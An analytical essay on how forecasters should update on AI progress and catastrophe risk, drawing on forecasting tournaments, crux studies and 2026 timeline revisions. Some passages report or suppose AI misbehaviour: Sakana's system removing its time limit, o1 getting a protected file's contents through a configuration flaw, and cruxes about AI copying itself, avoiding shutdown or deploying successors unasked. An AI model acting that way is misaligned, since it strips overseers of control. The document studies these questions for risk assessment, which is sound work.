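In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts at 50%. It predicts a result that is 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 10% likely if it's false. The source reporting on that result has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive report 20% of the time. One positive report raises the hypothesis to 65%. A second raises it to 77% if it comes from an independent source and to 80% if it comes from the same source. The same source raises it more because an unreliable source would give two positive reports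 only 4% of the time, so the second report raises the probability that this source is reliable, which started at 20%, to 76%.

Bovens and Hartmann showed that separate sources are better whenever $(1-a)(1-r)$ is below one half, where $r$ is the chance that a source is reliable and $a$ is how often an unreliable source gives a positive report. In the example, this product is 0.64. It is probably much lower for company announcements, since a company with a weak model will still usually find something good to announce. If $a$ is 80% and $r$ stays at 20%, the product is 0.16.

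Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, reject Bovens and Hartmann's assumption that an unreliable source gives a fresh random answer each time, because many real sources have a constant bias. For example, a company that trained its model on the test questions will get a high score however often it repeats the test. With a constant bias, a second report from the same source adds nothing, so the probability of the hypothesis stays at 65%, while a report from an independent source still raises it to 77%.

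Claveau and Grenier also show that a second success in a new area can lower confidence. In their example, a hypothesis starts at 50% and a source is 75% likely to be reliable. Each of two findings is 33% likely if the hypothesis is true and 1% likely if it's false. When the source reports the first finding, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 79%. When the same source reports the second, it falls to 67%. Both findings were fairly unlikely even if the hypothesis was true, so two positive reports suggest that the source always gives a positive report. The probability of such a bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

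A company that reports astonishing successes in one field after another, and never a failure, might deserve less trust with each announcement. Outside testing avoids this problem, as long as the testers don't share the company's flaws. Separate research teams can still share mistaken assumptions or a habit of publishing only successes.

These exceptions aren't rare. Claveau and Grenier tried a wide range of assumptions and found that testing slightly more varied predictions failed to strengthen the evidence in about 28% of cases. They conclude that seeking variety is a useful rule of thumb but not a law.

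### Which results would be new evidence?

For someone who already believes that general progress continues, a result is new evidence about risk only if it bears on something else that matters. Here are some examples:

| Result | What that person could learn about risk |
|---|---|
| Another newspaper covers the Riemann proof | Nothing |
| The same model gets a high score on another coding test | Almost nothing |
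| AI proves another theorem with similar methods | Almost nothing |
| AI does well for months at work that nobody can easily check | Whether the ability extends beyond checkable fields |
| An AI system designs and trains a better successor without help | Whether AI progress can speed itself up |
| An AI system evades its operators in ordinary use | How dangerous transformative AI would be |
| Safety researchers try hard to provoke such behavior and fail | The same, with the estimate going down |

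In a survey about 2025, forecasters could learn little from test scores but more from other results. Most of the 421 forecasters were fairly new to the field and expected very powerful AI within about fifteen years, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyze the survey. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were nearly as accurate about a test of machine-learning research but underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points.

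The median forecaster did much worse at predicting effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised forecasts to about $19 billion at most. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. For these forecasters, the revenue figure and the new risk rating were better evidence than another score that matched the trend, because they were more surprising and about different things.

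### Counting the failures

When hundreds of results appear every month, the most striking one will be impressive whether or not general progress continues. In an invented example, researchers around the world try AI systems on 200 hard problems each month. Each attempt has a 3% chance of a striking success if general progress continues and a 1% chance if it doesn't. In either case, the attempts are independent.

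A success on a problem named in advance is much better evidence (a ratio of 3) than "AI did something amazing this month" (a ratio of 1.15), because at least one success somewhere is likely either way, as it was for the company that tried its model on 20 problems.

Now suppose two striking successes make the news. A reader who multiplies their ratios gets 9. But the other 198 attempts failed, and each failure is slightly less likely with general progress, with a ratio of 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Multiplying 198 of these gives 0.018, so the ratio for the whole month is 9 × 0.018, or about 0.16:

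| Successes in 200 attempts | Ratio if the reader counts only successes | Ratio if the reader also counts failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 81 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 729 | 14 |

Two successes are evidence against general progress, because we would expect two without it and about six with it. That makes this result about six times as likely without general progress as with it. A reader who sees only the headlines misjudges both the direction and the strength of the evidence.

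Scott Alexander, the blogger who argued against learning from dramatic events, describes a real case of selective reporting in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a September 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten. The Japanese company Sakana had announced an "AI scientist" that ran computer experiments and wrote papers about them. Its creators said the papers were good enough for a leading conference. But the only judge was another AI system, which, as Alexander understood it, accepted just one of eighty papers. That paper wasn't among the dozen or so that Sakana released.

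Readers usually can't find out how many attempts failed, but they can choose a fixed list of problems or tests in advance and follow all of them, including the ones where nothing happens.

### When the surprises all go one way

A forecaster who keeps being surprised in the same direction should start to doubt their model of AI progress. Conservation of expected evidence means they can't expect to revise their forecasts upward on average. If their median forecasts are sound, about half the results should be above the median.

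Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that their model is too slow, and that if it is, 80% of results will land above their median forecast. If the model is right, 50% will, so each result above the median has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in favor of "my model is too slow". One such result raises the probability that the model is too slow to 29%, two raise it to 39%, and five in a row raise it to 72%, provided the results are independent under either possibility.

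The five results may still be weak evidence about risk if they only show that progress continues. But the forecaster's 90% and 50% for general progress probably came from the same model that has just failed, so the limit of 1.8 may be wrong too. The forecaster needs to redo those numbers, along with their forecasts of things that haven't happened yet. If they change only the forecast for the latest AI system, they will be likely to make the same mistake with the next one.

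The 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, known as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had 169 participants and shows how hard such surprises can be to interpret. By mid-2025, the organizers could score 38 of its 172 questions. They reported the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On AI, forecasters had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

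| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, their combined probability would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 based on the experts'. That would favor the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65.

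But better language models produced all four outcomes, so this is clearly double counting. If the outcomes had been certain to happen or fail together, the Olympiad result would have implied the other three, and the factor would be 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. The true figure is probably between 3.7 and the earlier figure, so someone who shared the superforecasters' view in 2022 still has good reason to expect faster progress now.

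The experts' better forecasts on AI are a weaker reason to adopt their estimates of risk. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

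In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants spent four months trying to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments, but neither side moved the other's views much. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

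### One strong model, then another

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explained why he changed his mind in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) (SWE means software engineering). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both been well above his expectations, but he didn't update much on this alone, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6, and probably the next versions of Codex, beat his expectations again.

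A second surprising result can be stronger evidence of faster progress than the first, though the two would have equal weight if they were independent. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of performing well above expectations if the old trend still holds and a 60% chance if progress is faster. The first surprise is then twice as likely if progress is faster. If it was luck, the next model should fall back toward the old trend, so the chance of another surprise may be only 10%. If progress is faster, the chance is still 60%, which is six times as high. Someone who started with a 15% credence in faster progress would go to 26% after the first surprise and 68% after the second.

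This only works if the forecaster raises their expectations after the first surprise. A new model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities, so Opus 4.6 would almost certainly beat a forecast made before Opus 4.5 came out, and comparing it with that forecast would count the same jump twice. Greenblatt seems to have avoided this, because he says the later models were above his expectations even after the earlier ones.

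His overall estimate changed less than this example might suggest. He had given about a 15% chance that by the end of 2028 AI research and development would be fully automated, which he defined as the point where firing all the human researchers would slow it by only about 5%. He raised that to perhaps 26%. Several new models, his own experiments with very large programming projects, and an expected increase in computing power for training had together roughly doubled the odds.

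He also said where his old model had failed. He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. The true figure now seemed to be about twenty times, and could be over a hundred. He had underestimated how much easy checking helps, both because companies can train AI on such tasks and because the AI can keep testing and correcting its own work. Correcting the model in this way is more useful than just changing a forecast date, because the corrected model also predicts where AI will still struggle. During the same period, he saw AI systems show poor judgment on less well-defined work, and thought their judgment was improving more slowly.

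Greenblatt also warns about a subtler kind of double counting. His earlier forecasts already assumed that progress would speed up as AI got closer to automating AI research. If a strong model leads him to conclude that AI is further along, he shouldn't add the whole effect of that speedup again.

### Milestones that moved nobody

The opposite mistake is to dismiss each result on its own as too weak to matter and never add them up. Ten independent results that each have a ratio of 1.2 together multiply the odds by 6.2, which raises a risk estimate from 1% to nearly 6%, but someone who rounded each ratio down to 1 would still estimate 1%.

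In his post about Sakana, Alexander lists milestones that people stopped counting as signs of intelligence once AI reached them, a pattern known as the AI effect. They include beating the world chess champion, writing poetry and finding new proofs. He thinks a single advance tends to look like a mere trick, but dismissing all of them looks more like moving the goalposts.

The same thing happened with signs of danger. Alexander writes that around 2010, people would have said that AI was dangerous if it lied to users, did things its creators didn't want, or tried to hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done all of these. Sakana's system removed its creators' time limit. In a hacking test, OpenAI's o1 had to break into a protected file. A setup mistake made the file unreachable, but o1 got the contents through another flaw in the computer's configuration. Alexander worries that "nothing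 will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

He doesn't claim the dismissals were wrong. Sakana's software showed a language model each error message and asked for a fix, so when the error was a timeout, removing the time limit was an obvious answer. OpenAI had told o1 to hack something. Both events were likely whether or not advanced AI will be dangerous, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1, and multiplying them together barely changes the estimate of risk.

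Suppose a person has explained away six AI milestones. They, or people they agreed with, chose each one because they thought only a truly intelligent or dangerous system would reach it, and each time they were wrong in the same direction. That person should be less sure that they can recognize a dangerous system, and less sure that the next thing AI can't do is what really matters.

Each excuse also implies a prediction. If o1 left its test environment only because people had asked it to hack, AI systems doing ordinary office work shouldn't break out of theirs. If some later do, that excuse can't explain their behavior, and anyone who relied on it should reconsider the earlier cases too.

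## What forecasters said would move them, and what did

It is easier to judge whether someone is explaining results away if they wrote down beforehand what would change their mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute got 22 people to do this for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Eleven were skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. Nine of these skeptics were superforecasters. The other eleven people were specialists who worried about AI. The institute found them mainly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

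The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for a million years.

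The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues say in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

### How much is a question worth?

The project looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate on a larger question. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants worked on 33 of them for up to ten minutes each and on four for about an hour each. For every question, they estimated the chance that an event would happen, usually by 2030, and gave their risk estimate if it did. The researchers then calculated the risk estimate if it didn't, since the two must average to the person's current estimate.

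They scored the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast. With $C$ for the event, $U$ for the catastrophe and $p$ for the current estimate $P(U)$, the formula is

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C),\,p\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C),\,p\big)$$

where

$$D(q, p) = q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

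$D$ is zero if the answer leaves the estimate $p$ unchanged, and it grows as the new estimate $q$ moves away from $p$. The researchers also express each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is the score for a question whose answer would settle the matter completely.

In their example, someone puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. That person's estimate would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms, the value of information is 0.0045 out of a maximum of 0.217, or about 2%. The better questions were roughly as informative for the concerned group.

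A question can have a low value of information even if one of its answers would be strong evidence. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%, would raise that to 1% if a certain event happened, and gives the event a 1% chance. The event has a likelihood ratio of about 10, but the skeptic expects the question to remove less than 2% of their uncertainty, because the answer will almost certainly be no. Value of information helps in choosing which questions to follow, but once an event has happened, the likelihood ratio determines how much to update.

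### What each side said it would do

Here are the median answers to eight of the questions. Every event has a deadline of about 2030.

| Event | Skeptics: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Concerned: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
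| AI writes and deploys better AI software without being asked | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% | 10% | 30% | 20.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 10% | 20% | 23.75% |
| AI can reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 65% | 25% | 16% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
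| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and needn't be consistent with one another.)

The METR finding is the only capability result that would move the skeptics strongly, multiplying their odds by about 10. They distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said they would take a real demonstration seriously. AI improving AI software on its own would double their odds, and a famous mathematical proof would multiply them by only 1.2.

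The concerned group expected the METR finding to make little difference, partly because members disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that advanced AI was closer. Others found it reassuring that testers would have caught the problem by 2030, and one participant couldn't say how the two effects would balance out.

Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If people whose judgment you trust have become much more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too, so the researchers don't think the forecasters were simply conforming. But the skeptics mostly didn't extend this trust to alignment researchers. Seven of the nine who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their estimates at all.

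### Why the best question closes only 5% of the gap

The METR question was the best one for bringing the two sides together. It was expected to narrow the disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, and to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point, for the median pair.

That pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, shows how this works:

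| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If METR found cause for concern, Yael and Blake would both become more worried, Yael much more than Blake, and the gap between their forecasts would widen from 22.7 points to about 30. If METR found nothing, Yael would become less worried and the gap would shrink to about 19.

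Blake's and Yael's estimates are expected to converge only because the two disagree about how likely the bad news is. By Yael's probabilities, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points, because her future estimates have to average to her current one and Blake's hardly move. By Blake's probabilities, it is about 20.9 points. The researchers used a compromise of 22% for the chance of the finding, which gives a gap between those two figures.

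Learning the answer to a question can also widen a disagreement. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, one concerned participant would go from 30% to 15%, while the skeptic paired with them would stay at practically zero. But both thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the concerned participant would go up to about 34%. On average, their disagreement would grow by about 10%.

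These results come from 22 people and mostly from ten-minute answers, so the exact rankings aren't reliable. When the researchers redrew the two groups at random from the same participants, the order of many questions changed, but the concerned group's interest in the alignment researchers' views stayed fairly stable.

### The mathematics question has probably come true

The exact question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved Hilbert problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. An AI system counts as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

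The Riemann hypothesis is on both the Hilbert and the Millennium lists. Alpöge guided the search for the proof himself, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A strict judge might still say the key pieces were Alpöge's, but the panel could then consider the solution OpenAI released in September to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is also on the Millennium list. Williams reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the day of the Riemann announcement. Only one solution has to count, so the answer is very likely yes, about three years before the deadline.

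The skeptics had given AI a 20% chance of solving a famous problem, while the group more concerned about AI had given it only 10%.

If the participants stand by their medians, the skeptics should now be at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%. The concerned group's apparent fall from 25% may not be real, because its overall median dropped to 20% during the project for other reasons, and some participants may have been giving their current estimate.

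Their answers also applied to a solution at any time before 2030. A solution in 2026 is more surprising than one in late 2029, and it leaves less time to prepare if it means AI is progressing faster. Someone who answered "no change" to the original question could therefore raise their estimate now without contradicting that answer. Finding out whether any of them have would require asking the same 22 people again.

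### Does near-certainty about powerful AI explain the small updates?

Both groups already expected powerful AI, which the study defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

Complete certainty that powerful AI will be developed would move the skeptics' risk estimate from 0.10% to 0.11% and the concerned group's from 25% to 28%. A result that only makes transformative AI more likely could therefore raise either group's estimate by a factor of at most about 1.1. This fits the skeptics' small reactions to mathematics, coding and economic growth. They could be very impressed by a proof and still have almost no reason to change their estimate.

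Some of the increases are too large to come from greater confidence that powerful AI will arrive. If AI wrote better AI software without being asked, the skeptics' estimate would double and the concerned group's would rise from about 21% to 30%. If the computing power needed for leading performance in some field of AI fell a hundredfold within a single month, the skeptics' estimate would triple. Participants must have thought that these events would make powerful AI arrive sooner or make its arrival more dangerous.

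The ceiling also doesn't explain why the two groups started so far apart even though they agreed about the arrival of powerful AI. One large disagreement was about what would happen after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Some skeptics thought that dangerous AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

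The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within a thousand years. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period.

Many skeptics' risk estimates depend heavily on how long they think people would stay in charge after powerful AI arrived. They already expect powerful AI by 2100, but a result that convinced them people would stay in charge for years rather than centuries could still greatly raise their estimate of risk by then. A mathematical proof is weak evidence on this question. An AI system that ran a large organization for years without people correcting it would be much better evidence. The researchers say they still can't fully explain why the skeptics expect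 people to stay in charge for so long.

### Did people later do what they said?

During the 2023 project, the concerned participants often didn't expect particular AI policies to change their estimates much. Yet six of the eleven lowered their estimates during those two months, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. One of them went from 60% to 30%.

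More time to think could also reverse an answer. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, would raise their estimate to 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A person who hasn't decided whether a disaster would make society take the risk more seriously or show that control had failed can't yet give a very useful conditional forecast.

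A later pair of studies allows a rougher comparison. In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a written test. AI reached that level within months. If the experts meant what they said, their estimates should have risen about fivefold.

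Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters about Active Site's biology trial. The forecasters expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, but only 5.2% did, about the same share as among those with just the internet. The forecasters' median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results.

If people had carried out the fivefold update, the figure before the trial should have been nearer 1.5%. This suggests that some forecasters didn't update as they had said they would, but it doesn't show it, because the panels and questions were different and AI companies had added safeguards in the meantime. A forecaster may also look closely at a test that AI has just passed and decide that it measured less than they had assumed. That can be a good reason not to update or an excuse. It would help if forecasters said in advance how they would tell the difference.

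The forecasters' reaction to the trial itself looks reasonable. The success rate was about a fifth of what they had predicted, but they lowered their risk estimate by only a third. That is about right if 40% of the risk depended on novices getting this kind of help, and if that part was proportional to the novices' success rate. The rest could come from skilled people or later AI systems, which the trial didn't test.

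Nobody has much experience checking conditional forecasts like these. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that close within two years, while the forecasters here were estimating risks as far away as 2100. When a condition does come true, many other things will also have happened that the forecaster didn't have in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that a person who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may imagine a harmless version of "AI resists being shut down", while a worried person imagines a frightening one. The two could give very different answers and still react identically to the same actual event.

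### A forecast that lasted a month

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to follow than risk estimates because forecasters publish them more often. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted how well AI would do at software tasks by the end of the year, using METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task.

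The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks of about five hours half the time. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up recently, Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 then came out, only two and a half months after its predecessor, and METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

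The measurement alone was weaker evidence than it seems. At the old pace, a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 should have reached about 6.5 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was consistent with both the old trend and much faster progress. METR had few very long tasks, and it could only guess how long some of them would take people.

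Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally and gave other reasons. Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's test that would take people longer than eight hours. AI agents had also done some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser. Cotra thought very long projects might not be much harder for AI than moderately long ones, because people can divide them into parts. A time horizon of a few weeks might then be enough for work of almost any size.

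However, Cotra's estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 stayed at 10%, even though the forecast for one ability had risen fourfold. Cotra thought that research also takes judgment and creativity, and that AI was still worse than people at both. Some colleagues had thought the 10% figure a bit high in January, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right again.

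### Three updates from one group

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that expects very rapid AI progress, published three updates to its forecasts in 2026. One of its milestones, the "automated coder", is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Another, the "superhuman AI researcher", is reached when such a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

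| Date | Main new evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Faster growth on METR's revised test; the performance of Opus 4.6 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 16 | How much AI speeds up programmers; AI companies' revenue | Forecasts became slightly earlier |
| November 10 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing | The whole group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

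According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Opus 4.6 affected the April forecast in two ways. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because several new models, including Opus 4.6, suggested faster growth. Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady doubling every four months, the second change shortens the forecast by about six months, over a third of the total shift.

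This isn't necessarily double counting, because one change concerns how fast the measured ability is growing and the other concerns how much of it is enough. But both could come from the same feeling that Opus 4.6 is very good, so it helps that the group listed them separately. The group also cited booming sales of AI coding tools and the confidence of some researchers at AI companies, though it gave the researchers' views little weight.

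By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had found new ways to predict when an automated coder would arrive without relying on time horizons. Their forecast barely moved, but they became more confident in it. A person can learn a lot without changing their estimate if the new evidence agrees with the old.

The group also compared events with *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, the figure had risen to about 75%, based on preliminary data.

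In November the forecasts jumped, mainly because METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speedup. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that by November had been below 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group now sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

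A result with a 4% chance can multiply a credence by up to 25, so a large update was possible. METR's estimate was also a different kind of evidence from another high test score, because it was about AI speeding up its own development, which is where most of the danger in the group's scenario comes from.

But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, the figure Lifland and colleagues used for May in one of their calculations. Someone using the METR report should average over that range instead of treating 1.7 as a measurement.

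The group tried several methods. When it kept only those runs of its model that reached a factor of 1.7 by November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Adding the slower figure for May moved the date later, and simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Selecting runs in this way is a conditional forecast, since the model already implied a date for progress this fast by November. But the model had assigned this outcome such a low probability that the result was also a reason to doubt the model, and the group couldn't settle where the model had gone wrong.

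### A large panel moved much less

In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

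Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

Forecasters' views of the most likely outcome changed more clearly than the averages did. The superforecasters' most common first choice went from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century by spring 2026. The share of experts who favored "technology of the century" also rose, from 38% to 53%.

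When the panel's survey opened on April 20, the best AI system on METR's test could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The gain from 1.5 hours was 84% of the increase the median expert had expected over more than eight months.

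The panel answered a broad question about 2040, half a year before METR's report on Anthropic, so it would be unfair to conclude that it paid less attention than the AI Futures Project. A person can also be surprised by a test score and still think that society will take decades to absorb AI. But the median expert's date for AI completing eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2030. The best system was already above three hours in May 2026, and even one doubling a year would bring it to eight hours before the end of 2027, so the 2030 date implied that progress would slow sharply.

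### Are small updates better?

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) examined a four-year forecasting tournament with almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Weaker forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. These results seem to favor the panel over the AI Futures Project.

However, good forecasters may need only small updates because their first answers are already close, so the finding doesn't show that smaller updates would improve someone's accuracy. The right size also depends on whether news arrives gradually, as weekly polls do before an election, or in a single report, as METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress did.

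Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also found that his own forecasts were too slow, even though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. If a forecaster makes small updates and most of them go the same way, the updates are probably too small.

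That record also weakens an argument about the 2023 project. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study wrote that if an argument can't persuade people chosen for their accuracy, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. This was a fair point about people whose record is in geopolitics, but their forecasting skills have since proved less reliable for AI progress, and nobody knows how reliable they are for AI risk.

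The advice to update often applies well to AI. Someone who revisits a forecast every month can respond to each new model as it comes out, and is less likely to suddenly find they are two years behind. The advice to make small updates suits risk estimates better than forecasts of progress, because most capability results are only weakly connected to catastrophe. When Lifland and his colleagues saw something their model had given less than a 4% chance, changing their dates only slightly would have meant trusting a model that had just failed.

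## Three results of 2026 worked through with numbers

In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates by years, while most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel hardly changed their forecasts. This section works through three results to show how large an update different assumptions justify. The results are the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's report that its agents finish nearly half of certain research tasks, and a test by Epoch AI in which two strong models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

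Every likelihood below is an illustrative judgment, because nobody can look up the probabilities needed here. Each comes with a reason, and a reader who disagrees with the reason can substitute another number.

### From pace to risk

All three results are evidence about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning had advanced by 6 points a year.

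Progress counts as accelerating if the index gains at least 28 points, twice the recent yearly pace, in any twelve-month period before the end of 2028. Otherwise it counts as steady, even if it slows down. The pace has more than doubled once already, so acceleration is plausible but uncertain. Its most likely cause is AI taking over AI research, and experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far that could go, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026).

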